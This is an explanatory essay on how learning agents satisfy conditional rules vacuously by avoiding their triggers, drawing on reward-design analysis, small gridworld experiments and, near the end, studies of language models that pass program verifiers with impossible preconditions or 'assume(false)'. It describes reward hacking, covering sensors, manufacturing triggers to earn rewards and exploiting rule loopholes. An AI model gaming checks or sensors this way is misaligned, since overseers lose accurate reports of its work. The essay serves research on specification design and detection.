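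Vacuity is also not quite the same quantity as avoidance. Bacchiani's score counts only the runs that satisfy the formula, and for a plain response formula it equals the share of those runs in which the trigger never occurred. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel on half of all days and delivers half of the parcels it picks up. It satisfies the rule on three days in four, and two thirds of those days have no pickup, so the score is 0.67. If the robot learns to deliver every parcel, the score falls to 0.5, although it picks up parcels just as often. Measuring avoidance requires counting triggers over all runs.

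### Three lookalikes

A trigger may be missing because it was unreachable. If the shelves are empty, or the gripper is too small for any parcel, the chance of a pickup is zero under every policy, and A is zero against every reference. A harder case is a warehouse where the robot can lift the parcels but can't get them through the door to the loading dock. Pickups are possible there, but every run with a pickup violates the rule. Bacchiani's "environmental floor" covers this case. It is the lowest vacuity score that any policy can reach while still satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In the warehouse with the narrow door, the floor is 1, so any policy that satisfies the rule must score 1, as an idle robot does. In a normal warehouse, the floor is close to 0, and the difference between an idle robot's score and the floor is due to the policy it learned.

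The trigger may also be absent by chance. This is a problem of small samples, as with the slow week in the warehouse logs. If a robot picks up a parcel on half of all days, independently from day to day, a week without a pickup has a 1 in 128 chance and should arouse suspicion. If parcels arrive on only one day in ten and the robot fetches every one, the chance is 48%. More runs settle the question, as does running the reference policy on the same sequence of arrivals, which removes chance differences in arrivals from the comparison.

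Lack of skill is the hardest of the three to rule out, because A doesn't exclude it. A robot that keeps fumbling its grip picks up fewer parcels than a human operator would, and its own behaviour is the reason. Bacchiani first checks whether the policy satisfies the formula, and treats a failure as a possible learning problem instead of a case of vacuity. This check detects an unskilled agent if the formula also requires it to reach a goal, but a clumsy robot satisfies the bare parcel rule just as an idle one does.

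A better test is to train the same robot for the same length of time with a reward for each pickup. If it learns to pick up parcels, something other than inability kept pickups rare in the original training. The training record also helps, since clumsiness probably doesn't explain pickups that were frequent at first and then disappeared. The two explanations can overlap, though, because a robot may be clumsy as a result of training that discouraged pickups before it had learned to grip.

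### Preventing the event or its detection

So far "the trigger occurs" has meant that the label is true, but a label is only a detector reading. Real detectors sometimes miss the event, and an agent may be able to influence how often they do. Leaving false alarms aside,

Pr(alarm) = Pr(fire) × Pr(alarm | fire)

where the last factor is the chance that the detector responds to a fire. An agent can lower the left side through either factor.

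Suppose a building has a 10% chance of a fire each year and its smoke alarm detects 95% of fires, so the chance of an alarm is 9.5%. One robot removes oily rags and other fuel, which cuts the chance of a fire to 1% and the chance of an alarm to 0.95%. Another robot partly covers the smoke alarm so that it detects only 9.5% of fires, which also cuts the chance of an alarm to 0.95%. For the rule "if the alarm detects smoke, evacuate the building", the two robots have the same trigger probability and the same A against every reference. But the chance of a fire that the alarm misses is 0.05% a year with the first robot and about 9% with the second.

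How easily an agent can avoid the trigger depends on where the labels come from. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the label can be computed either from properties of the state or from the agent's observations. If a simulator reads "fire" directly from its own state, the agent has no detector to cover, but if the label comes from a robot's own camera, the robot can avoid the label by looking away. A physical robot always depends on sensors, and the risk is greatest when those sensors are within its reach.

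A faulty reading can have the same effect without any action aimed at the sensor. In one version of Maoz and Ringert's forklift, the station sensor sometimes reported a station where there was none. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station, which broke the assumption that the reading stays constant while the forklift is stopped. The controller then went into an endless loop of stopping.

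Separating the two kinds of prevention requires a second measurement of the event, one that the agent can't affect, such as an inspector's check for scorch marks. One can then calculate A for both the event and the label. Removing the rags gives a positive value for both, while covering the alarm gives a positive value only for the label. If the label *pickup* comes from a pressure sensor in the gripper, the parcel robot can slide parcels onto its back without setting it off. It could then move more parcels than the human operator while the labels record no pickups.

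## How the training objective creates a motive to avoid the trigger

Training a robot to maximise satisfaction probability gives it a reason to prevent pickups if it can. Suppose that each delivery independently succeeds with probability 0.95, that a lost parcel stays lost, and that each parcel has its own pickup and delivery propositions, so delivering one doesn't make up for losing another. A run with *n* pickups then satisfies the rule only if all *n* deliveries succeed, which has probability 0.95ⁿ.

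| Pickups in the run | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| Endless | 0 |

Each pickup multiplies the satisfaction probability by 0.95, so the best number of pickups is zero. A more reliable robot has the same motive in a weaker form. If 999 deliveries in 1,000 succeed, twenty pickups have a satisfaction probability of 0.98, compared with 1 for standing still. Any risk of failure makes standing still strictly optimal. If deliveries never failed, all the options would tie at 1, and how the learner breaks ties would determine whether the robot did any work.

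If all parcels share the same propositions, as in G(pickup → F deliver), one delivery satisfies the requirement for every earlier pickup. After twenty pickups, only the last parcel matters, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0.95. On an endless run it is 1, because a robot that keeps trying makes infinitely many deliveries. Giving each parcel its own proposition stops the robot from ignoring nine parcels in ten, but also gives it a stronger reason to pick up none.

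The objective also stops guiding the robot after its first mistake. Once the robot has lost a parcel, the run violates the rule whatever happens next, so the robot has no reason to deliver the remaining parcels. If a conveyor belt pushes parcels into the gripper forever, the objective gives no guidance even at the start, because every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. A learner that maximises this probability may then return any policy. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) notes this problem for formulas that no policy can satisfy.

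### Softer versions of the same objective

Designers often add small rewards for progress, because a single reward at the end of a run gives a learner little guidance. Bacchiani proves that one common kind of progress reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reward at each step is the change in a score that measures how close the run is to acceptance. Over a run, these changes sum to the final score minus the initial one, and the final score depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula. A robot with such rewards may learn faster, but if deliveries can fail, it still does best by standing still.

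Littman and colleagues relax the formula itself because they consider "always" too strict for endless runs. An action that is certain to keep the agent in a good state satisfies "always good" with probability 1, while an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step satisfies it with probability 0. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish such actions in every case. In their variant of temporal logic, each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step, and "always" counts as satisfied if it expires before anything has gone wrong.

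Suppose the parcel robot makes one pickup a day, and after each day without a loss the rule expires with probability 0.1. The satisfaction probability V of endless pickups then obeys

V = 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9V)

which gives V ≈ 0.66 instead of 0. With a daily expiry probability of 0.01, V is about 0.16. Standing still has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the change narrows the gap without reversing the order. "Eventually" can expire too, in which case a delivery may come too late, and this adds to the risk of every pickup.

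Jones and colleagues propose maximising robustness, a number that measures how strongly a run satisfies a formula. A condition such as "the distance is less than 1 metre" scores 1 minus the distance, and its negation scores the distance minus 1. "Or" takes the higher of two scores, "eventually" takes the highest score over a period, and "always" takes the lowest. In their simulations of robot navigation, maximising robustness produced policies with a higher probability of satisfying the formula than maximising that probability directly. Their example task requires the robot to keep visiting certain regions, so it can't gain by staying put.

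The same scoring rules favour avoidance when the task is a response formula. Suppose that coming within 1 metre of the shelf counts as a pickup and coming within 1 metre of the loading dock counts as a delivery. A robot parked 9 metres from the shelf scores 9 − 1 = 8 on "no pickup" at every step, so its whole run scores at least 8. A robot that goes to the shelf scores 0 or less on "no pickup" at that moment, and the later delivery can raise the score to 1 at most. The robot therefore scores higher by parking far from the shelf than by delivering, even if every delivery is certain to succeed.

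### Rewards for deliveries and penalties for failures

Under satisfaction probability, a successful delivery is worth no more than standing still. The obvious remedy is to pay for deliveries. Let the robot earn *r* for each delivery and lose *c* for each lost parcel, and let standing still earn 0, although a designer could give it a value of its own. The average gain from a pickup is

0.95r − 0.05c

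so the robot picks up parcels only if 0.95r is at least 0.05c, which means that *c* may be at most 19*r*. At exactly 19*r* it has no preference. For a general success probability *q*, the limit on *c*/*r* is *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 99 for a parcel with a success probability of 0.99 and about 2.3 for one with 0.70.

This threshold expresses a judgment about acceptable risk, and designers can set it badly without noticing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares three trips: the car stays parked, crashes halfway, or arrives safely. For a given reward function, there is a probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

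value of parking = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

Setting the three values to 0, *r* and −*c* gives the parcel robot's threshold, with *c* = 19*r* at *p* = 0.95.

The paper could make the comparison for nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher total to the car that crashed halfway than to the car that stayed parked. The other two ranked these trips correctly but still allowed far too much risk. Even under the strictest function, driving would score higher on average than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

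One argument for such low penalties is that a high penalty can stop a car from ever learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so under a realistic penalty it may correctly conclude that its current driving is not worth the risk, and stay parked. The parcel robot could likewise learn to avoid the trigger, even if the reward makes delivery the best policy in the end. Suppose it delivers only 30% of parcels early in training and the penalty is 10*r*. Its average reward per pickup is then 0.3r − 0.7 × 10r = −6.7r. With practice it would deliver 95% and average 0.45*r* per pickup, but it may give up pickups long before then.

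*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. For the parcel robot, the initial penalty would have to be below about 0.43*r*, the break-even point at 30% success. This schedule helps only if the final penalty is below 19*r*. Otherwise the robot learns to deliver but stops delivering as the penalty rises.

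Timing also affects the threshold, because most learners discount later rewards and penalties. An agent that gives less weight to a trigger's distant penalties has a weaker motive to avoid the trigger. Suppose a delivery earns its reward 10 steps after the pickup, but the penalty for a lost parcel comes at step 40, when the shift ends. If each step of delay reduces a reward or penalty by 5%, the extra 30 steps shrink the penalty, relative to the reward, to about a fifth of its nominal size. The limit on *c* then rises from 19*r* to about 89*r*.

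*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* trained a simulated cleaning robot with a penalty for unfinished work. The robot earned 1 point for picking up dirt and lost 2 if it still held that dirt when the episode ended. Leaving aside the extra rewards that guided its movements, picking up dirt was worthwhile if the robot had a better than even chance of reaching the bin in time. It delivered two of the four units of dirt, was still carrying a third at the end, and had not picked up the fourth. The paper attributes the shortfall to the 40-step limit. The third unit supports this explanation, since a robot avoiding pickups would have left it on the floor.

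### Rewards for every response

If each delivery earns a net reward, the robot gains by making more of them, and it may run out of parcels. It can then carry a parcel from the loading dock back to the shelf and deliver it again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the same incentive in a cleaning robot: if it earns a reward for cleaning up messes, it may make messes on purpose. The paper also describes a robot that earns a reward for seeing no messes, which might close its eyes. If a designer rewards the robot for cleaning up messes instead of for seeing none, the robot loses its motive to avoid the trigger but gains a motive to create it.

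An agent can manufacture a trigger without doing anything visibly wrong. In the earlier example of the button for late parcels, the chance of a press was 0.15 a day if the robot delivered promptly and 0.95 if it did nothing. Suppose the robot now earns *r* for each press it answers successfully, and 95% of its attempts succeed. Prompt delivery earns an average of 0.14*r* a day. Waiting for the customer to complain and then delivering earns 0.90*r*, because the robot answers more requests, even though the customer gets worse service.

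Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied whether language models learn to exploit rules of the kind that govern institutions. Their classification of loopholes includes manufacturing problems to resolve them. For 32 simulated settings, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes in them. They didn't tell the model to look for loopholes. With reinforcement learning, it rediscovered 61% of them, compared with 54% when they drew the same number of answers from the model without that training. The 61% covers loopholes of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often models manufacture triggers.

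A partial remedy is to subtract *r* from the robot's reward whenever a parcel goes back from the dock to the shelf. A round trip then adds nothing, and the robot's total depends on how many more parcels are at the dock at the end of the day than at the start. But this only works for triggers whose reversal the designer anticipated. It wouldn't stop a robot with access to the ordering system from placing orders itself.

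### Counting only the runs with a trigger

Another option is to ignore the runs without a trigger and maximise the chance of a response given that the trigger occurred:

Pr(F deliver | F pickup) = Pr(F deliver ∧ F pickup) / Pr(F pickup)

For a robot that never picks anything up, this conditional probability is 0 divided by 0. *Conditional Probabilities over Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés and van Rossum, 2008), which extended model checking to conditional probabilities, avoids this by taking the maximum only over policies that give the condition a positive probability. This excludes the idle robot but not a robot that makes one pickup in a million days, and the objective does not depend on how often the robot works.

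It does account for which parcels the robot chooses. Suppose one parcel arrives each day. Half the parcels are small boxes, which the robot delivers with probability 0.99, and half are awkward ones, which it delivers with probability 0.70. Under the objectives described so far, three policies rank as follows, with all values per day.

| Objective | Accepts both kinds | Accepts small boxes only | Accepts nothing |
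|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0.845 | 0.995 | 1 |
| *r* per delivery, penalty of 2*r* per loss | 0.535*r* | 0.485*r* | 0 |
| *r* per delivery, penalty of 10*r* per loss | −0.705*r* | 0.445*r* | 0 |
| Chance of delivery given a pickup | 0.845 | 0.99 | undefined |

The robot that accepts only small boxes scores higher on the conditional objective than the one that accepts everything, although it delivers 0.495 parcels a day and the other delivers 0.845. The robot with a penalty of 10*r* also refuses awkward parcels, but the designer can change that by lowering the penalty, whereas the conditional objective has no such setting. A robot trained on the conditional objective would refuse even parcels with a 0.98 probability of success, as long as it could wait for better ones.

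The robot's motive to avoid awkward parcels is easy to see in a method that Christel Baier and other researchers developed for computing the best conditional probability. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method sends every run that can no longer meet the condition back to the initial state. For the parcel robot, refusing a parcel is therefore equivalent to drawing a new one. It can refuse awkward parcels without penalty until a small box arrives, and then succeed with probability 0.99.

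Češka and colleagues replace the restarts, which make the computation slow, with a test that connects this objective to rewards and penalties. Write T for the event that the trigger occurs and R for the event that the response occurs. The best conditional probability is at least λ exactly when some policy with a positive chance of T satisfies

Pr(R ∧ T) − λ Pr(T) ≥ 0

Splitting Pr(T) into its answered and unanswered parts turns the left side into

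(1 − λ) Pr(R ∧ T) − λ Pr(T without R)

This is the average reward of an agent that gains 1 − λ for an answered trigger and loses λ for an unanswered one. At λ = 0.95, the penalty is 19 times the reward, the same ratio as in the parcel robot's threshold. To find the best conditional probability, one raises λ until the agent's highest possible average reward falls to zero. In the example, this happens at λ = 0.99, where the penalty is 99 times the reward and only small boxes are worth picking up. Maximising the conditional probability is therefore like setting the penalty as high as possible without making the expected reward of every pickup negative.

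The agent may also gain by making a bad run drop out of the count. Andrés and van Rossum give an example in which the agent succeeds at once in three runs out of four. In the fourth it must choose between two actions, and a run counts only if a certain condition holds throughout. Their example leaves one probability open, and setting it to 0.2 gives these outcomes:

| Action in the fourth run | Succeeds | Fails | Breaks the condition |
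|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Second | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Under the first action, 82.5% of all runs succeed and 87.5% count, so the conditional probability is 0.943. Under the second, only 75% succeed, but only 77.5% count, so the conditional probability rises to 0.968. The agent does better by choosing the action that can never succeed, because that action removes most of the bad runs from the denominator.

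Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, find a similar effect when the agent maximises its average points over the runs that reach a goal. With the free parameter in their example set to 10, half of the runs reach the goal with 10 points. In the other half, the agent can go straight to the goal with no points or gamble. Each gamble adds a point but has an even chance of ending the run short of the goal. Going straight to the goal gives an average of 5 points. Gambling forever gives an average of 10, because every run in the second half then misses the goal and is left out of the average. The optimal policy gambles twelve times and then goes to the goal if the run hasn't ended, which gives very slightly more than 10.

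The optimal number of gambles depends on the 10 points in the first half, which an agent in the second half can no longer reach. Similarly, the parcel robot refuses an awkward parcel today because small boxes arrive on other days. If all parcels were awkward, it would accept them. A learning method that values each situation only by what can happen afterwards can therefore miss the best policy for this objective.

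The conditional objective can also reward an agent for causing the trigger. The standard version requires only that both events occur, in either order, and Češka and colleagues observe that an agent that has already reached its goal should maximise the chance of also meeting the condition. A robot that has already brought the parcel would gain by getting the customer to press the button. Requiring the response to come after the trigger removes this incentive, but a robot that is certain it can answer a request still has a reason to provoke one.

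These effects occur only if the agent can influence the condition. If Pr(T) is the same under every policy, the denominator is constant, and the agent does best by answering as many triggers as possible. The designer can get close to this by conditioning on "a parcel is waiting" instead of "the robot has picked up a parcel". A refused parcel then counts as a failure, and accepting both kinds scores 0.845, compared with 0.495 for accepting only small boxes. This works only if the robot can't prevent parcels from arriving.

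### Ignoring obligations until they arise

The motive to avoid a trigger also requires foresight, because the agent must connect a pickup now with a possible failure later. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes agents that plan without making this connection. The agents live in a simulated world with apple trees and a river, and infer their community's rules by watching others. Each obligation has a trigger, a response and a time limit. For example, a cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

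Each agent plans in one of two modes. In the first, it collects apples and accounts for the penalty for breaking any prohibition, but ignores obligations. When a trigger occurs, the agent switches to the second mode, where it treats the required response as its goal and looks for the way to reach it with the lowest penalty. If several obligations are outstanding, it fulfils them in the order they arose.

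In the first mode, two routes that differ only in whether they set off the trigger have the same value. The agent therefore has no motive to avoid the trigger, however difficult the response is. It has no motive to set off the trigger either, so a parcel robot of this kind would still need some reward for fetching parcels.

Oldenburg and Tan adopted the two modes to make planning manageable. Their experiments concern how agents learn and pass on rules, so they didn't test whether the design prevents antecedent avoidance. The protection comes from the planner alone, because the underlying reward function penalises agents for unfulfilled obligations. An agent that maximised it over the whole run would have the usual reason to avoid triggers it might fail to answer.

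The drawback is that the agent also ignores triggers that a sensible person would avoid. Suppose a robot must evacuate the building if there is a fire, and the evacuation takes an hour. A shortcut past the solvent store saves one minute but has a 10% chance of starting a fire. A robot that took the evacuation into account would expect the shortcut to lose six minutes and save only one, so it would go the long way round. The two-mode planner takes the shortcut and plans the evacuation only once a fire has started. For the same reason, a cleaner following the river rule has no incentive to act at 29% pollution.

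An agent that doesn't look ahead can also take on more tasks than it can finish on time. If a parcel robot picks up three parcels at once, each due within 20 steps, and each delivery takes 10 steps, the third arrives 10 steps late. A robot that looked ahead would have picked up only two.

A designer could prevent the fire by adding a prohibition on starting one, since the planner counts penalties for violating prohibitions in both modes. The robot would then avoid causing fires but still have no motive to avoid picking up parcels. The designer would have to specify in advance which triggers the robot should prevent.

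## Measurements on trained agents

The arguments about incentives concern which policy an objective ranks highest, but they don't establish which one a learner ends up with, especially when several tie for first. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani trained agents in worlds with response formulas and measured how often the successful ones had avoided the trigger.

### Two routes across a frozen lake

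The main experiment uses FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal square without stepping into a hole. Bacchiani added the labels *act* and *reset* to the grid and used this formula:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The agent must reach the goal, stay out of the holes and, if it ever visits *act*, visit *reset* afterwards. An agent that stands still fails because it never reaches the goal. But an agent can avoid *act* and still meet the other requirements, so its avoidance is harder to notice than that of an idle parcel robot.

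Two routes to the goal take eight moves each. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, and the other goes around *act*. Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task reward, so satisfaction probability and total reward, the two figures researchers usually report, are the same for both.

The strengthening test distinguishes the routes by replacing *reset* with "false". The last part of the formula then becomes G ¬act, which holds only on the route that avoids *act*. Bacchiani's vacuity score is the share of successful runs that pass this test, so in FrozenLake it is the share of successful runs in which the agent never visits *act*. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

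A high score could mean that the map has no other route to success. In worlds this small, a computer can check this by listing every plan of action, for instance, and finding the lowest score a successful policy can get, called the environmental floor. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the route through *act* and *reset* is always available and always works. An agent that avoids *act* therefore has an equally good alternative.

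Bacchiani compares agents that perform about equally well by subtracting the average score of an agent's matched peers from the agent's own score. A positive result, or excess, means that the agent satisfies the formula more vacuously than its peers do.

### How the reward affected the choice of route

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards:

- **Task reward only:** the agent earns the game's ordinary reward, and the formula plays no part.
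- **Sparse acceptance:** the agent earns a reward at the end of a run if the run satisfies the formula.
- **Distance-based shaping:** the agent also earns small rewards along the way for getting closer to satisfying the formula.

All the agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. The situation includes the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy, so an agent can tell whether it reached a square before or after *act*.

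| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Agents that avoided the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Distance-based shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

Bacchiani reports both the excess and the number of sparse-acceptance agents for which it was positive, 44 of 50. The other two counts in the last column can be worked out from the means. Moves in this version of the game never slip, so an agent that always takes its top-rated action follows the same route every time and scores either 0 or 1. Counts of 44, 28 and 24 reproduce all three means to three decimal places. One task-only agent didn't satisfy the formula, so it has no score.

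Task-only agents, which had never been rewarded for satisfying the formula, avoided the trigger 57% of the time because many good routes miss *act*. Agents trained with sparse acceptance avoided it 88% of the time. With the task-only agents as the reference policy, the chance of the trigger fell from 0.43 to 0.12, so antecedent avoidance as defined earlier, A, is about 0.31.

The evidence that shaping reduces avoidance is weaker. Shaping's excess is clearly negative, but the comparison group includes the sparse-acceptance agents, whose high scores raise the average. Compared with the task-only agents alone, the difference is 48% versus 57%, which chance could easily produce in groups of 50.

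Sparse acceptance and shaping have the same optimal policies, so the gap between them must come from the learning process. One plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that under the sparse reward the agent learns to avoid *act* from its early runs, when it moves more or less at random. A run that misses *act* earns the reward by reaching the goal, but a run that visits *act* must also find *reset*, so fewer of those runs earn anything. The first rewards then come mostly from runs that miss *act*, and the agent learns to repeat them. With shaping, an agent that has visited *act* can earn something for reaching *reset* even if it later falls into a hole.

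Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a second learning algorithm, and different learning rates and exploration schedules, to check whether the result depended on one setting. A visit to *reset* never fails in this world, so the experiment leaves out the risk of failing to respond, which was the parcel robot's main reason for avoiding requests. Both routes therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1, and the experiment measures how learners choose between them. If *reset* failed even occasionally, avoiding *act* would be strictly better under both formula-based rewards. Both groups would then probably avoid *act* more often, but nobody has measured this here.

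### Taxis, water tanks and other worlds

In Bacchiani's version of Taxi, another standard exercise, the agent must pick up a passenger and drop them off within 22 steps. A further clause, G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R), requires it to visit a maintenance location if a warning comes on. Bacchiani trained five agents with each of three rewards, and all 15 kept the warning from coming on.

The formula's reward can't explain this, because the task-only agents avoided the warning too. Bacchiani classifies the case as "invariance", meaning that the environment fixes the role of the clause whatever the training method. For Taxi, the evidence is that all the agents did the same thing, which is weaker evidence than a floor of 1. All 15 may have taken a convenient route that happened to miss the warning while another route through it remained open. Whether such a route existed matters for blame, because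 without one the agents had no choice.

A simulated water tank gave the opposite result. The controller must keep the water level within bounds. Whenever it opens or closes the valve, it must also leave the valve in that position for two more steps. Agents trained on the formula satisfied it almost always, with a vacuity score of 0 for both switching clauses. The controller could not avoid the trigger, because the water would eventually reach a limit if the valve never moved. A designer who can make the environment force the trigger in this way doesn't need to worry about avoidance.

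The effect of sparse acceptance did not recur in OfficeWorld, where an agent collects coffee and mail in either order before going to an office. The formula joins the two orders with "or", so the order the agent doesn't use is vacuous. Each order was unused in roughly half the agents, and the choice of reward made no clear difference. This formula has no trigger to avoid, so the result doesn't contradict the one from FrozenLake, but it means that sparse rewards don't make every kind of clause more vacuous.

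In some worlds, some agents learned too little to allow a comparison. One grid requires the agent to visit coloured squares in order and, if an enemy comes near, to be far from it at some later point. Bacchiani trained 11 agents with each reward. All 11 agents with shaping satisfied the formula. None of the task-only agents did, even after a million runs, and none of the sparse-acceptance agents did, even after two million. Avoiding the vacuity of sparse rewards is therefore only one reason to use shaping, and probably not the main one in a large task.

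The clear evidence that reward affects avoidance therefore comes only from FrozenLake. Bacchiani acknowledges both this and the small size of all the worlds. Their size makes it feasible to calculate exact floors and make exact comparisons with the best possible policy. For a robot with cameras, an auditor could still estimate the vacuity score from recorded runs, but would have to approximate the floor and look for roughly similar policies to compare.

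### Weakening a clause and retraining

One way to test whether a clause influenced an agent is to weaken the clause, train again and compare the results. In FrozenLake, replacing *reset* with "true" gives G(act → F true), which always holds, so the weakened formula requires only that the agent reach the goal and stay out of the holes. A difference in routes between the two groups of agents may not be due to the clause, and the clause may have had an effect even if the routes are the same.

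Bacchiani proves that such comparisons can mislead. The argument has three steps:

1. Every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one.
2. If some policy satisfies the original formula with probability 1, it therefore satisfies the weaker one with probability 1.
3. No policy can exceed a probability of 1, so this policy is optimal for both formulas, with either sparse acceptance or distance-based shaping.

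In FrozenLake, both eight-move routes are optimal before and after the weakening, so whether two groups of agents settle on the same route might depend on how the learner breaks ties.

Such comparisons can still be useful despite the theorem. An idle parcel robot satisfies the parcel rule with certainty. It also satisfies the weakened rule, as any behaviour does, so the two objectives share an optimal policy, as the theorem states. But if deliveries can fail, a policy that risks a failed delivery is optimal only under the weakened rule. If robots gave up pickups under the original rule but kept making them under the weakened one, that would be evidence of a real effect, once the experimenter had ruled out tie-breaking.

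Bacchiani also examined 173 published task specifications to see how often weakening a formula gives a usable experiment. Some replacements turn the formula into a constant. Others produce the same formula as a replacement elsewhere, so the experimenter can't tell which part mattered. Only 631 of 4,526 formula parts passed the checks on the formula's text. In Bacchiani's own benchmarks, no weakened formula passed every check.

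A control experiment showed that the influence of training can be measured with a better design. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents on an objective that required a visit to *act* and 50 on one that forbade it. No policy can be perfect for both, so the theorem doesn't apply. Every agent learned to satisfy its objective. On a statistical measure of difference in the states visited, the two groups scored 0.618, above the threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance (p = 0.0005).

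This experiment is a useful check on the measuring instrument, but an easy one to pass. One objective required the visit and the other banned it, so a difference in behavior was expected. The experiment doesn't show how strongly a clause that only *permits* avoidance influences an agent. The comparison between the sparse-acceptance and task-only agents is still the study's best evidence on that question.

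### When the trigger is a warning light

If two agents perform equally well but one satisfies a clause more vacuously, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the agent that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards that behaviour. Engineers should also add tests that force the trigger, because an agent that always avoids the trigger hasn't shown how it would respond.

The first part of this advice works well for parcels but much less well for maintenance warnings. A warehouse operator wants a robot that delivers parcels rather than one that never picks any up. But a hypothetical sixteenth taxi in the experiment could set off the warning, visit the maintenance location and still drop off its passenger on time. Its vacuity score would be 0, while the other 15 score 1. All 16 would earn the same task reward, so anyone following the advice would choose the sixteenth.

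Whether the company should prefer the 15 taxis whose warning stayed off to the sixteenth depends on why it stayed off. If the warning signals worn brakes and the 15 taxis brake gently, the company should keep them and get rid of the sixteenth. If the warning comes on after a routine inspection and the 15 taxis skip their inspections, the sixteenth is the better taxi. The 15 taxis score 1 in both cases, because the score depends only on whether the warning came on. Matching the taxis on task reward doesn't distinguish the cases either, because that reward covers the passenger's trip and not the state of the brakes.

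Bacchiani's enemy formula raises the same problem. An agent that stays far from the enemy throughout a run vacuously satisfies "if the enemy is near, eventually be far from it". Preferring agents that satisfy it non-vacuously would favor those that get close enough to the enemy to need to escape.

Retraining to reduce vacuity could make matters worse. A taxi rewarded for exercising the clause gains by setting off the warning and then visiting the maintenance location. Similarly, a parcel robot that earns *r* for each answered button press gains by waiting until customers complain.

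Forcing the trigger is much safer advice. Engineers can start the taxi with the warning already on and watch whether it drives to the maintenance location. This tests the response without favouring taxis that cause warnings. It is also likely to reveal weaknesses, because an agent that learned early to avoid a trigger has had little practice responding to it. If the taxi fails, engineers can start some training runs with the warning on, so that it learns to respond without being rewarded for wearing out its brakes. But a taxi that skips inspections might also pass, because the test only checks what the taxi does once the warning is on, not why the warning is usually off.

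### Preconditions that nothing can meet

Bacchiani's agents are tiny by the standards of current AI. The nearest evidence from large models comes from language models that write programs together with machine-checkable proofs. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, each function has a contract. Its precondition states which inputs the function accepts, and its postcondition states what must be true of the output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the result is in the list and no other element is larger. A program called a verifier then tries to prove, for every possible input,

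precondition → postcondition

This is a material conditional with the same loophole as the one in the parcel rule. If the precondition is "false", no input meets it, so the verifier accepts the function whatever its code does.

An agent that avoids a trigger changes what happens, for example by leaving the parcel on the shelf or keeping the taxi's warning light off, whereas a language model that writes "false" as a precondition changes the rule. Other programs may still need the largest element of a list, but the guarantee no longer covers any list. The parcel robot would be doing the same thing if it edited its own rule to read "whenever you pick up a parcel that weighs less than nothing, deliver it". Preventing an event requires some control over the world, while writing an impossible precondition requires only control over the text of the specification. The evidence on generated code therefore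 bears on whether AI systems satisfy conditionals vacuously, but it does not directly show how often they would prevent an event.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, showed how such loopholes can spread. Their system used a language model to translate Dafny programs into Verus, then gave the model the translations that passed verification as examples for the next round. It filtered out suspicious translations, including those with trivial preconditions. When they turned off filtering in a test on 100 programs, the model first produced one program containing "assume(false)", a debugging statement that tells the verifier to accept a contradiction as true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the program passed. After it was added to the examples, the model soon used the same trick in all its programs. The statement is in the code rather than the contract, but it works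 by the same logic as an impossible precondition.

Reinforcement learning can create the same pressure. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. A model earns 0.05 for output that contains usable code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it passes the verifier, and up to 0.50 for a contract that rules out wrong outputs. Without a safeguard, the impossible precondition "requires false" would earn 0.50 because it compiles and verifies, even though it rules out nothing. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns only 0.20. A perfect contract would earn 1, but a model that can't yet write one does better with the vacuous contract. *SpecRL* therefore gives vacuous contracts a reward of 0. *Re:Form* (2025) compares the model's contract with a reference and rewards weaker preconditions, so an impossible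 precondition can't earn that reward.

A model can also make a task trivial with a precondition weaker than "false". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of adding the precondition that an array has length 0, so that a function has to work only on empty arrays. To prevent this, the experiment gave no reward if the model changed the contract it had received. The average reward on held-out problems still rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but an inspection of logged answers found that part of the success came from contracts that were already weak, which the model could exploit without changing them. In one problem, the "then" part of the contract required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0.

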